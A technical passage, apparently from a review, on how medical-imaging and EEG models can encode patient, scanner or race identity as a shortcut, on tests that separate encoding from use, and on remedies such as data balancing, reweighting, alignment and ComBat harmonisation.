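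Another way to break the connection is to remove the target pattern from the image and leave the signatures. If a model still predicts the label, it must be using something other than that pattern. In *A critic evaluation of methods for COVID-19 automatic detection from X-ray images*, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained networks on what was left. The results were similar to those with complete X-rays.

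The networks were trained on the blacked-out images, so the experiment shows that a network can score highly on these datasets without seeing the lungs. A network trained on complete X-rays might still use the lungs. Testing this would require giving it blacked-out images without retraining it. But a large black rectangle is unlike anything in its training data, so its score might fall only because the rectangle disrupted it. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the image gives some idea of how much disruption to expect.

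The shape of the covered area can reveal the label too. If software traces each lung and blacks it out, the outline still shows the size of the lung, and the software may trace diseased lungs badly. Covering the same rectangle in every image avoids this. A score above chance still does not prove that the model uses identity, because information outside the target, such as an enlarged heart or a swollen limb, may be a real sign of the disease.

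A score at chance does not prove that the images carry no signature, since it may lie in the part that was covered. Keeping only the lungs has the same problem, because they may carry the signature too. Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the markers and corners would leave many of these regions. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* reports signs of dataset bias even when the lungs were isolated before classification. The same doubt applies to training methods that penalise a network for relying on areas outside the lungs, such as the one that Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*.

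Camera traps allow a version of this test without image editing, because wind and moving shadows often trigger them when no animal is there. If a network is forced to name a species for these empty pictures, and its answers match the animals most common at each camera, the background alone is enough to produce those answers. Medical images have no equivalent of these empty pictures, so it is usually better to leave them intact and change φ, as long as the data include patients and controls from every source.

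## Finding out whether a trained model uses the identity it encodes

A network can *encode* which scanner an image came from without *using* that information in its diagnosis. Suppose an embedding holds two numbers, where the first rises with the disease and the second identifies the scanner. If the network's final layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0, a probe can identify the scanner from the embedding every time, even though the second number doesn't affect the diagnosis.

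The φ test directly measures a model's use of identity, but it needs patients and controls from every scanner. When those are missing, or when researchers want to know how identity affects the model's decision, they can examine the embeddings or compare several trained versions of the model.

### Race in chest X-rays

Much of the debate about encoding and use concerns race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays the networks reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, even at hospitals that had supplied no training data, although radiologists are not thought to be able to identify race from X-rays. Obvious explanations did not account for this performance, since body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65.

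The result does not hold for every kind of image. In heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race was harder to predict and that the models transferred poorly between hospitals. The models seemed to predict race from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

Gichoya and colleagues showed that networks could recognise race, and concluded that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" in ways that affect patients' health. Their evidence for this conclusion was indirect. They combined their own result with other studies' findings that diagnostic models made more errors for some racial groups.

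Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, objected that a network can encode race without using it to detect disease. They replaced the final layer of a network trained to detect disease with one trained to predict race, keeping the other layers frozen (a linear probe on the network's embeddings). They then did the same with networks that could not have learned to use race in diagnosis. The table gives the AUROC for telling each group from the other two.

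| Source of the embeddings | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease network, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease network, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The third network was not trained on any X-rays, yet a probe could predict race from its embeddings about as well as from the disease network's. The score of 0.78 is therefore almost no evidence of how the disease network makes its diagnoses. Researchers who report a probe's score should also report it for networks like the last two.

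Two tasks can even depend on the same features and still be unrelated. If *a* and *b* are independent features with equal variance, *a* + *b* might indicate the disease and *a* − *b* the patient's race. Predicting either one requires both features, but knowing one does not help to predict the other.

Glocker and colleagues call a positive probe result necessary but not sufficient for showing that a model uses the identity it encodes. It is necessary when the probe is linear, is applied to the last embedding and has enough data. The model's final layer is also linear, so if its scores differ on average between two groups, a linear probe can find that difference. At an earlier layer, or with few records, a probe that performs at chance is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't use identity. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can detect more than a linear one, but the existing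 final layer can't use some of what it detects. It shows what another model, or the same model after more training, could use.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for signs that a disease-prediction network used the race information it encoded. They trained another network to predict disease, sex and race together. Race could be predicted much better from this joint network than from the disease network (AUROC was about 0.17 higher), but the diagnoses were no better. In the joint network, disease, sex and race mostly varied along separate directions of the embedding. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease network used race, though they warn that their plots could miss a weak link. The disease network's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) did differ somewhat between Black patients and the others.

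### Erasing the identity

A more direct test is to remove the identity from the embeddings and see whether the label predictions change. Researchers call this *erasure*.

In a simple example, four records have embeddings that are single numbers. Person A has 1 at rest and 3 during mental arithmetic, and person B has 7 at rest and 9 during arithmetic. The number identifies the person, but no threshold separates rest from arithmetic. If we subtract each person's average, both people have −1 at rest and +1 during arithmetic. The number then no longer identifies the person, and a threshold at zero separates rest from arithmetic perfectly.

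When we know the identity behind every record, subtracting the averages (and adding back the overall average) is the smallest edit that removes all correlation with identity, as *LEACE* (2023) proves. The same work derives a transformation that also applies to records of unknown identity. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) writes it as

r(E) = E − Σ<sup>1/2</sup> P Σ<sup>+1/2</sup> (E − μ)

where E is an embedding, μ the average embedding and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the embedding's numbers vary together. It works in four steps:

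1. Subtract the average, and multiply by Σ<sup>+1/2</sup> (an inverse square root of Σ). This rescales the embeddings so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
2. Apply the projection P, which keeps only the directions along which the identities' averages differ.
3. Multiply by Σ<sup>1/2</sup> to return to the original scale.
4. Subtract the result from the embedding.

LEACE removes one direction from the embeddings for two scanners and up to k − 1 for k people, so the embeddings need more than k − 1 dimensions. Afterwards, every identity has the same average embedding, and a linear classifier can predict identity no better than one that ignores the embedding. LEACE changes the embeddings less than any other transformation that achieves this with linear operations and a constant shift.

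LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, as *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) points out. If a feature averages zero for two people but ranges from −1 to 1 for one and from −5 to 5 for the other, LEACE leaves it unchanged, and a classifier that squares the feature can still tell them apart. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) proposes a method that also removes nonlinear traces, but some of the information needed for the task is lost.

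An identity can also remain readable within each diagnosis after erasure, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls conditional leakage. Suppose that 75 of 100 patients are on device 1 and 75 of 100 controls are on device 2. Let the embedding consist of y, which is +1 for patients and −1 for controls, and z, which is +1 for device 1 and −1 for device 2. LEACE removes the device by leaving only y − 0.5z, which averages zero on both devices. But among patients, it is 0.5 on device 1 and 1.5 on device 2, so we can still identify the device perfectly once we know the diagnosis.

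If each person has a fixed label, erasing identity information from the model's representation also erases label information, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model was using identity.

### Evidence that race is encoded but hardly used

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used six foundation models to produce frozen embeddings of 230,697 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. They applied linear removal to 24 patient attributes, one at a time, and each time retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings, such as fluid or an enlarged heart. They used the fall in AUROC to measure how much the attribute contributed.

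| Attribute | AUROC for reading it | Average fall after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to read than sex or race, but mattered more than ten times as much. The strength of the association between the attribute and the finding in the data was the best predictor of the fall, and explained about half of the variation. Race could therefore matter more in a dataset where it was more strongly associated with the diagnosis.

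Despite these small figures, the original classifiers may still have given race some weight. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so other features correlated with race could have made up for its loss. After linear removal, a nonlinear probe still predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, better than the linear probes had done on the full embeddings. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their claim to linear use. When they repeated the test on five of the attributes with nonlinear erasure, removing sex and race still had the smallest effects.

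The study also shows why unequal accuracy across racial groups is poor evidence that a model uses the race it encodes. The models' AUROC differed by 0.069 on average between the best- and worst-served of four racial groups. Removing race from the embeddings left this gap almost unchanged (0.071 before and 0.070 after, in the six models). The gap more likely comes from differences in how common the findings are and how they look in each group, along with chance in the smaller groups.

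### Comparing models that encode more or less

Other evidence suggests that some networks do use such traits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the training method and its settings. They then measured how well a trait could be read from each network and how much the network's rate of missed disease differed between groups. The difference tended to be larger when the trait was easier to read. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise a healthy X-ray, 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Networks that encoded these traits less also tended to be fairer at other hospitals.

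This is stronger evidence than *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* provides, which reports that a single network both encodes race and misses more disease in Black patients. But Yang and colleagues did not vary the encoding alone, and a change in training method can affect both the encoding and the errors without one causing the other.

The two sets of results may also be compatible. Kim and colleagues froze the foundation models and trained only a linear classifier, whereas Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, which could build race or age into their features. They also measured different things, and a shortcut can shift the error rates at a fixed threshold in opposite directions for two groups while barely changing the AUROC.

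*Shortcut testing*, or ShorT, deliberately varies how strongly a network encodes an attribute. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict both the diagnosis and the patient's age, using two output layers fed by the same embedding. During training, they multiplied the age layer's influence on the shared part of the network by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes age information into the embedding, a negative factor pushes it out, and zero gives an ordinary diagnostic network. They used 25 factors and trained five networks with each.

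For each of the 125 networks, they measured how well a probe could predict the patient's age. They also measured the network's unfairness, defined as how quickly its true and false positive rates changed with age. If networks that encode age more strongly are also more unfair, this suggests an age shortcut.

The researchers tested this on pleural effusion in the NIH chest X-rays. Patients with effusion were 3.1 years older on average than those without. By leaving out some X-rays, they also made a biased dataset, with an age gap of 11.2 years, and a balanced one. A negative correlation in the table means that networks with a smaller error in predicting age were more unfair.

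| Training data | Correlation of age error and unfairness | p |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | −0.668 | under 0.001 |
| Balanced | 0.116 | 0.22 |

The comparison between datasets also confirms Glocker and colleagues' point that being able to read an attribute from a network does not show that the network uses it. Among networks whose probes predicted age about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on the balanced data and by 47% per decade for those trained on the biased data.

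Brown and colleagues also used ShorT to find a race shortcut in the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, where some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. For acne, they concluded that age was not a shortcut, even though patients with acne were 18.6 years younger than the others and the network was much less sensitive in older patients. The correlation for acne was −0.177 (p = 0.075), hardly different from the −0.224 they count as a shortcut for effusion. With roughly a hundred networks in each analysis, the difference could easily be chance, so the acne result is better described as undecided.

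Training 125 networks also takes a lot of computation, and training an embedding to encode less age information can damage features that the diagnosis needs. Brown and colleagues excluded effusion networks with an AUROC below 0.8 for this reason. The method suits traits that many people share, and it should work for scanners or hospitals if the unfairness measure is replaced by the difference in sensitivity and specificity between them.

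### Heat maps

A heat map, or saliency map, marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. It is the quickest of these checks and can expose a shortcut with a fixed location, such as a lettered marker in the corner of an X-ray. Researchers can then swap or cover the marker, as DeGrave and colleagues did, to test whether it changes the prediction.

Heat maps are much less useful when the signature is spread over the whole image. Gichoya and colleagues found no region that consistently drove the recognition of race. When they covered the regions marked by the maps, the AUROC fell but was still at least 0.67, and in most cases a ninth of the image was enough to recognise race almost as well as the whole image. *ShortKit-ML* adds that heat maps can miss a local sign whose position varies, such as ECG leads on the chest, which may show that a patient is being monitored.

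A map also shows only where the network found something. If the map highlights the lungs, the network may be detecting pneumonia or the scanner's noise in that part of the image.

### Three EEG foundation models

Lin and colleagues combined several of these tests in the audit that introduced the term Identity Trap. They examined three EEG foundation models, LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. They chose two datasets with varying labels and two with fixed labels, so that each pair had one label with an EEG marker established by earlier research and one without. Mental arithmetic, for example, changes rhythms at the front and back of the head in most people, but no such marker is established for sleep deprivation.

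They began by asking how much of the variation in the embeddings comes from differences between people. For each person c, with n<sub>c</sub> records and average embedding f<sub>c</sub>, they calculated

SS<sub>person</sub> = Σ<sub>c</sub> n<sub>c</sub> ‖f<sub>c</sub> − f‖²

where f is the average of all embeddings. Dividing this by the total squared distance of the records from f gives the person's share of the variance. The label's share is calculated in the same way, with classes in place of people. In the example of four records with the values 1, 3, 7 and 9, the total is 40, of which 36 comes from the person and 4 from the label, or 90% and 10%.

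The table gives the range across the three models, before and after *fine-tuning*, which means further training of the whole network on the task.

| Task | People | Label | Known marker | Person's share, before | Person's share, after | Change in label's share (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic | 36 | Varying | Yes | 27–30% | 45–60% | +1.5 to +8.4 |
| Sleep deprivation | 36 | Varying | No | 31–39% | 49–51% | −1.9 to −0.1 |
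| Alzheimer's disease | 65 | Fixed | Yes | 46–59% | 79–82% | +0.6 to +6.6 |
| Stress | 14 | Fixed | No | 18–21% | 53–81% | −0.5 to +0.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the person's share was 13 to 89 times as large as in random embeddings. Random embeddings also differ a little between people by chance, so their expected share serves as the baseline. With S people and N records, it is (S − 1)/(N − 1). For mental arithmetic, the baseline is 35/1,706, or 2.1%, and LaBraM's share was 26.8%, which is 13 times as large.

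The shares are easier to interpret than these multiples, which are a poor way to compare datasets because the baseline shrinks as recordings get longer. LaBraM's share was similar for mental arithmetic (27%) and sleep deprivation (31%), but the multiples were 13 and 37 because the sleep data contain more segments per person.

Fine-tuning raised the person's share in all 12 pairs of model and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points. The label's share rose clearly only where a marker was already known. Lin and colleagues take this to mean that fine-tuning strengthens whatever is already prominent in the embeddings. However, when each person's label is fixed, the person's share includes the label's, so the two can rise together. In REVE's embeddings for Alzheimer's disease, the label's share of the total rose slightly after fine-tuning, but its share of the differences between people fell from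 about 10% to 6%.

The extra information about people did not help with new people. Fine-tuning beat a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings in only three of the 12 pairs, by at most 3.4 points of balanced accuracy. The researchers also probed each network's layers and found that a person's identity could be decoded within the first two or three transformer blocks.

None of this shows that the networks use identity to predict the label. Even a large share of variance would not affect the prediction if the final layer gave it no weight, and a small share could still determine the prediction. The next test, erasure with LEACE, comes closer to measuring the effect on the label, but only for varying labels.

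On mental arithmetic, erasing identity information raised the balanced accuracy of a linear classifier by 12.0 points for LaBraM, 6.0 for CBraMod and 7.4 for REVE. Before erasure, a simple classifier using hand-chosen EEG features had beaten all three models with 84.7%. After erasure, LaBraM slightly exceeded it, at 87.5%. Differences between people seem to have obscured the label, as in the four-record example. This is a different problem from a shortcut, in which a model uses identity to predict the label.

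The gain recurred in three further datasets with known markers, where it ranged from 4 to 27 points, so all 12 pairs of model and dataset with a known marker showed a gain. Lin and colleagues calculate a p-value of 0.0002 from this, but the 12 results come from only four datasets, and the three models may well succeed or fail together on the same recordings. If we count datasets instead, four gains out of four would happen by chance one time in 16. In two external datasets without a known marker, accuracy fell in five of six cases, by up to 18 points.

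One result suggests that the gains may not fully carry over to a new user. After erasure on mental arithmetic, a linear probe identified the person 0.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for guessing. We would expect a score below chance if the erasure had been fitted on the probe's test records too, because a person's training and test records then deviate from the common average in opposite directions. If the label test used the same transformation, it relied on recordings of the new people at rest and during arithmetic, which a device would not have the first time someone used it.

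Erasure was also incomplete for REVE. A nonlinear probe still identified people from its erased embeddings 56% of the time on sleep deprivation and 40% on stress, compared with at most 7% for LaBraM and CBraMod.

### The background of the spectrum

Lin and colleagues then looked for the physical carrier of identity. They fitted the power spectrum of each recording with a smooth background plus separate peaks for the brain's rhythms:

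log<sub>10</sub> power(f) = b − χ log<sub>10</sub> f + peaks

The first two terms, with an offset b and a slope χ, describe the *1/f background*, which is the decline in power as the frequency f increases. The shape of this decline differs between people. To remove the background, the researchers divided the signal's amplitude at each frequency by the fitted background, kept the timing of the waves unchanged, and converted the result back into a signal. They then ran the models on this signal and probed the new embeddings for the person's identity.

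Flattening the whole spectrum reduced identity recognition by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod on all four datasets. Removing the peaks changed it by less than one point, so the procedure itself did not cause the fall. Some of the fall may still have come from feeding the models unusual signals, since flattening the spectrum alters a recording much more than removing a few peaks does. However, label accuracy mostly changed little and sometimes rose, which suggests that the embeddings had not simply become worse.

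The background is only one of several features that carry identity. On mental arithmetic, removing it lowered the accuracy of recognising people from LaBraM's embeddings from 87.6% to 69.2%, which is still 25 times the rate of guessing. Removing it made almost no difference for REVE (1.2 points at most), but the two models differ in too many other ways for us to tell why.

### Where people change in different directions

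A model can also fail on new people because of domain shift. To check for this in the two varying labels, Lin and colleagues calculated the direction in which each person's average embedding moved between the two conditions. They then calculated the cosine between the directions for every pair of people and averaged the results. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

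For mental arithmetic the average was 0.07 to 0.15, so people's embeddings moved in weakly similar ways. For sleep deprivation it was about 0. Each person's embeddings changed detectably but in no common direction, so what a linear classifier learned from some people was of little use for classifying others. A device calibrated on one tired person might work well for that person but not at all for another.

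For Alzheimer's disease, no such comparison is possible, because nobody in the data was recorded both with and without the disease. The models reached a balanced accuracy of 75% to 81% on new people, but a stable trait could explain this as well as the disease could. Each person also had only one recording, so the share of variance attributed to the person includes anything specific to that session. More recordings of each person would separate the effect of the person from that of the session, but not from that of the diagnosis. Lin and colleagues recommend checking whether the features a model relies on match an independently established sign of the disease.

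The audit is also small, with one dataset of each type and at most 65 people in any of them. The finding that identity dominates the embeddings is well supported, since it held in every pair. The conclusion that fine-tuning strengthens only known markers is much less certain, because it comes from comparing two datasets with two others.

### When the tests disagree

ShortKit-ML ran 13 detection methods on embeddings from two collections of chest X-rays, and the methods often gave conflicting results. On one collection, linear probes flagged sex in six of seven networks and race in none, while clustering methods flagged both in all seven.

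ShortKit-ML's developers suggest that models encode race in a more diffuse, nonlinear way than sex, and that linear probes cannot detect this encoding. But Kim and colleagues detected race with linear probes, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.90. They used over 180,000 images, whereas each ShortKit-ML test used about 2,000 or fewer. ShortKit-ML also reduces each result to a yes or no, so it can miss a moderately readable trait that falls just below the threshold. The missed detections may therefore reflect the sample size and the choice of threshold as much as how the models encode race.

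Counting how many methods agree has similar problems. Without the three methods that raise false alarms on artificial data, support for a sex signature on the first collection drops from 6–8 of 13 methods to 3–5 of 10. Another four of the 12 methods used on the artificial data never raised an alarm, because they rely on training behaviour or prediction errors that those data did not contain. The rule that seven of 12 must agree therefore required agreement from four of the remaining five.

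It makes more sense to combine the tests according to what each can establish:

1. Run every detector on shuffled identity labels first, and drop any detector that still raises an alarm.
2. Treat the identity as encoded if any remaining detector finds it reliably in new records. A nonlinear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails does not contradict it.
3. Test for use by changing something, such as the identity in the embeddings, the strength of the encoding, or the link between identity and label in the test set.
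4. If these disagree, give most weight to the φ test where the data allow it, because it examines the model's actual predictions and makes no assumption about how the embedding stores the identity.

Suppose a linear probe identifies the scanner easily, and erasing scanner information from the features leaves accuracy unchanged, but sensitivity is much higher on one scanner and specificity is much higher on the other. The unchanged accuracy does not show that the model ignores the scanner. The retrained classifier may have used scanner information that remained in other features, or that information may have improved predictions on some images and worsened them on others. Comparing the model with one trained without the link between scanner and label, as recommended for the φ test, would help to show whether the model uses the scanner.

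## Designing the data so that identity cannot stand in for the label

Researchers planning a study can prevent much of the correlation between identity and label, and those working with an existing dataset can often reduce it by dropping some people or reweighting their data. Correcting the signals afterwards is less reliable, because corrections tend to fail where identity and label are most closely linked.

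### Recording people in both states

When the label is a state that can change, researchers can record each person in both states, as Lin and colleagues recommend. If everyone contributes equal amounts of each, recognising the person gives no information about the label. The same can be done for some diagnoses, such as depression. Researchers could record people during an episode and again after recovery, although any medication started in between would also make the two recordings differ.

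Half the participants should rest first and half should start with arithmetic. If everyone rests first, drying electrodes and growing tiredness will distinguish the two states, just as slow drifts did in the block-design experiments.

### Recording patients and controls side by side

When each person's label is fixed, patients and controls should use the same devices, with the same operators, in the same weeks. Random booking may not achieve this in a small study. Booking one patient and one control for each device every morning keeps the numbers equal even if a device breaks or the study ends early.

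The people who assign the diagnoses can also differ between sites. In the seven-site depression dataset, Wong and colleagues had one team of evaluators assess participants at four of the sites. Their model's balanced accuracy on a held-out site rose to 69.75% as they increased the number of training sites from two to six. This is weak evidence that variety between sites helps in itself, because each added site also brought more people, and the held-out site was the one that had recorded patients and controls in separate periods.

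Stimuli should vary within each class, and preferably between participants too. If each of the 123 people in the emotion dataset FACED had watched 28 clips from a pool of 280, instead of the same 28, each clip would have had about 12 viewers, and a network would have had ten times as many clip signatures to memorise. Having fewer viewers per clip would make it harder to use methods such as CLISA, which Li and colleagues describe as training a network to give similar embeddings to different people watching the same clip. However, such training also rewards the network for recognising clips.

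### More people or longer recordings

With a fixed budget, researchers must choose between recruiting more people and recording each person for longer. Bomatter and Gouk (2025), in *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*, varied the two separately on three EEG datasets with over 1,000 people each. Two tasks had a fixed label: telling normal from abnormal hospital recordings, and telling healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. The third was sleep staging, where the label changes during the recording. They always tested on people who were not in the training data.

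With 40 segments per person, accuracy rose strongly on all three tasks as the number of people grew from 25 to several hundred, then began to level off. At the upper end, recruiting another 1,600 people would have raised accuracy by only about 1%. Most studies use far fewer people. Bomatter and Gouk cite a 2019 review of deep learning on EEG in which half the datasets had fewer than 13 people.

Longer recordings helped more in some tasks than in others. For the two diagnostic tasks, extra segments from the same people helped little, but spreading the same number of segments over more people clearly helped. In sleep staging, data from 25 people with the maximum number of segments worked as well as data from 400 people with five segments each. The maximum was as high as 640, so the 25 people may have supplied eight times as much data. Recording 25 people is still cheaper, because one night's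 sleep yields hundreds of segments.

Learning theory suggests why. With n people and m segments from each, the gap between the error in training and the error on new people shrinks roughly as

1/√n + 1/√(nm)

For 100 people with 10 segments each, this is 0.100 + 0.032 = 0.132. Recording everyone for four times as long lowers the sum to 0.116, while recruiting four times as many people lowers it to 0.066. The first term reflects differences between people, and it matters little if those differences are small or the model is insensitive to them.

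These results do not show that the networks trained on few people were using identity shortcuts. An EEG can be abnormal for many reasons, as Bomatter and Gouk point out, so a small group may not include enough forms of disease. Training on more people should also weaken the shortcut, because personal differences average out in larger groups. At the largest spread of personal offsets that Saeb and colleagues simulated, the average offsets of two groups of 10 people typically differ by 2√(2/10), or about 0.9, nearly as much as the disease effect of 1. With 1,000 people per group, they differ by about 0.09.

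Artificially altering recordings did not substitute for recording more people. Bomatter and Gouk tried three alterations, including randomly rescaling each channel, which might imitate differences in skull thickness, and found no consistent benefit. Pretraining mostly made up for short recordings, though it also helped when there were few people. In detecting abnormal recordings, a pretrained LaBraM with 10 to 20 segments per person matched one without pretraining that had 320.

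### Balancing data that already exist

In the earlier example with φ = 0.5, device 1 has 75 patients and 25 controls, and device 2 has the reverse. The simplest remedy is to reduce every combination of device and diagnosis to the size of the smallest. This leaves 25 people in each, or 100 of the original 200, and lowers φ to 0.

Unequal groups can also bring φ close to 0. For example, keeping all 100 patients, the 25 controls on device 1 and eight of the controls on device 2 makes about three-quarters of the people on each device patients. This keeps 133 people, but the estimated difference between the average patient and the average control is no more precise than with the 100 people in equal groups, because there are so few controls.

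Reweighting keeps everyone but makes some people count more in the training loss. Each combination should have a total weight of 50, so people in the groups of 75 get a weight of 50/75 = 2/3, and people in the groups of 25 get a weight of 2. Unequal weights make averages noisier. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / (150 × 4/9 + 50 × 4) = 150

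So reweighting is worth 150 people here, compared with 100 for subsampling. With N people split equally between the diagnoses and between the devices, subsampling keeps N(1 − φ) people, and reweighting has an effective sample size of N(1 − φ²), for positive φ. For 200 people, this gives:

| φ | Left after subsampling | Effective size after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 150 | 188 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
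| 0.9 | 20 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Reweighting may work less well for large networks than these figures suggest. A network that fits every training record almost perfectly has a loss near zero on each, so doubling a record's weight changes little. Group-robust training methods are meant to address this problem. Subsampling avoids it because it doesn't use weights, but a network trained on fewer people can memorise them more easily. To measure how much accuracy is lost merely because the dataset is smaller, developers can also train on a random subset of the same size, as Brenner and colleagues did with voice recordings.

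Balancing real datasets can mean discarding much more data. If we kept equal numbers of patients and controls at each site in the depression dataset, only 146 of the 827 people would remain. Eighty of them would come from the site that recorded patients and controls in separate periods, so only 66 would have properly comparable recordings. Pairing each patient with a control of similar age from the same site would reduce the number further. Developers can still use the excluded people's records for pretraining without labels.

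### Normalising each person's signal

Instead of removing people, researchers can try to remove the differences between them. The simplest way is to rescale each feature x using that person's own mean μ<sub>p</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>:

z = (x − μ<sub>p</sub>) / σ<sub>p</sub>

This requires no labels, so it also works for new people once enough of their records are available. *SATTC* (2026), a method for identifying from EEG which picture someone is viewing, does something similar with embeddings. It estimates the mean and covariance for a new person from their unlabelled test records or from a calibration period.

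When each person's label is fixed, their mean may reflect the diagnosis. In the simulation by Saeb and colleagues, subtracting each person's mean would remove the disease effect along with the personal offset, leaving only noise.

Normalisation can also go wrong when the label varies within each person, if people spend different amounts of time in each state. In the erasure example, person A's values of 1 at rest and 3 during arithmetic became −1 and +1. If that person only rests during calibration, the mean is 1 and the two values become 0 and 2, so a threshold at zero no longer separates them properly because the resting value falls on it.

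Using a resting recording as the reference for everyone avoids this problem. The survey by Li and colleagues describes one method that divides the power spectrum during a task by the person's resting spectrum, and another in which a network learns to estimate the resting background and subtract it. These methods help with diagnosis only if the disease changes how people respond to the task, because any effect also present at rest will disappear.

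### Aligning covariance matrices

EEG channels also differ between people in how strongly they vary together. Euclidean alignment corrects for this. If X<sub>i</sub> is one of a person's n trials, stored as a table of channels by time points, the method first averages the trials' covariance matrices and then rescales each trial:

R = (1/n) Σ X<sub>i</sub>X<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup>

X̃<sub>i</sub> = R<sup>−1/2</sup> X<sub>i</sub>

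Afterwards, every person's average covariance matrix is the identity matrix, so on average the channels have equal variance and are uncorrelated. For classifiers that take the covariance matrices C<sub>i</sub> as input, *Physics-informed and Unsupervised Riemannian Domain Adaptation for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the equivalent formula C̄<sup>−1/2</sup>C<sub>i</sub>C̄<sup>−1/2</sup>, where C̄ is the person's geometric mean.

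With a single channel, alignment divides the variance by the person's average variance. Suppose person A has a variance of 4 when imagining a left-hand movement and 16 for the right, while person B has 1 and 4. A variance of 4 could then mean either hand. After we divide by the averages, 10 and 2.5, both people have 0.4 for the left and 1.6 for the right.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Euclidean Alignment with Deep Learning for EEG Decoding* (Junqueira, Aristimunha and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on two datasets of 9 and 14 people who moved their hands or imagined doing so. Alignment improved accuracy on new people by 4.33% and cut the time training took to converge by more than 70%. One version of the test estimated R for the new person from only the first 24 trials, which is closer to real use than estimating it from the whole recording. *Learning aligned EEG representations with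 subject-specific encoders* (2026) likewise estimates R from one run and applies it to the person's other runs, so the held-out trials don't affect the estimate.

Both datasets had varying labels. If a disease instead raised the variance in all of a patient's records, dividing by the patient's average would cancel the effect. A model could then use only the variation around that average.

Aligning whole sites has the same weakness. Mellot, Collas and colleagues (2024), in *Geodesic Optimization for Predictive Shift Adaptation on EEG data*, predicted age from the EEG of 1,564 people at 14 sites with considerably different age ranges. Aligning each site's average to the identity matrix made predictions worse on all three performance measures, because the site averages partly reflected age. In simulations, the same alignment worked well when only the signals differed between sites, but badly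 when the outcomes also differed.

Their solution, GOPSA, partially aligns each site, using C̄<sup>−α/2</sup> in place of C̄<sup>−1/2</sup>, with α between 0 (no alignment) and 1 (full alignment). During training, it learns α for each site along with the age model. For a new site, it sets α so that the average prediction equals the site's known average age. The researchers compared this with shifting each site's predictions to match its average age, using five different combinations of training sites. GOPSA had a smaller average error in all five. However, both methods require the average outcome at the new site. For a diagnosis, that would be the share of people there who have the condition, which a hospital may not know in advance.

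### Harmonising sites with ComBat

ComBat, originally a correction for batches of genetic data, is widely used to combine brain scans from different sites. It models a feature y of person j at site i as

y<sub>ij</sub> = α + βd<sub>ij</sub> + γ<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>ij</sub>

where α is the overall average, d<sub>ij</sub> a variable whose effect β should be preserved (such as age or diagnosis), γ<sub>i</sub> the site's shift, δ<sub>i</sub> its scale and ε<sub>ij</sub> the remaining variation. The corrected value is

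y\*<sub>ij</sub> = (y<sub>ij</sub> − α − βd<sub>ij</sub> − γ<sub>i</sub>) / δ<sub>i</sub> + α + βd<sub>ij</sub>

If researchers leave the diagnosis out of ComBat's model, ComBat can remove differences due to the disease as if they were site effects. In the 75/25 example, suppose a feature is 1 in patients and 0 in controls, and the devices are identical. The feature averages 0.75 on device 1 and 0.25 on device 2. ComBat shifts both averages to 0.5, which reduces the difference between the average patient and the average control from 1 to 0.75. In a table like this one, the shift multiplies the difference by 1 − φ², so the difference disappears when φ = 1.

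Including the diagnosis protects the disease effect, but correcting a test person's data then requires that person's diagnosis. The corrected value contains the term βd<sub>ij</sub>(1 − 1/δ<sub>i</sub>), so on a device with δ<sub>i</sub> = 2, half of the estimated disease effect comes directly from the label the model is supposed to predict. Fitting ComBat on the whole dataset before splitting it also leaks information, because the test data then influence the estimates of γ<sub>i</sub>, δ<sub>i</sub> and β.

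### Comparing the remedies

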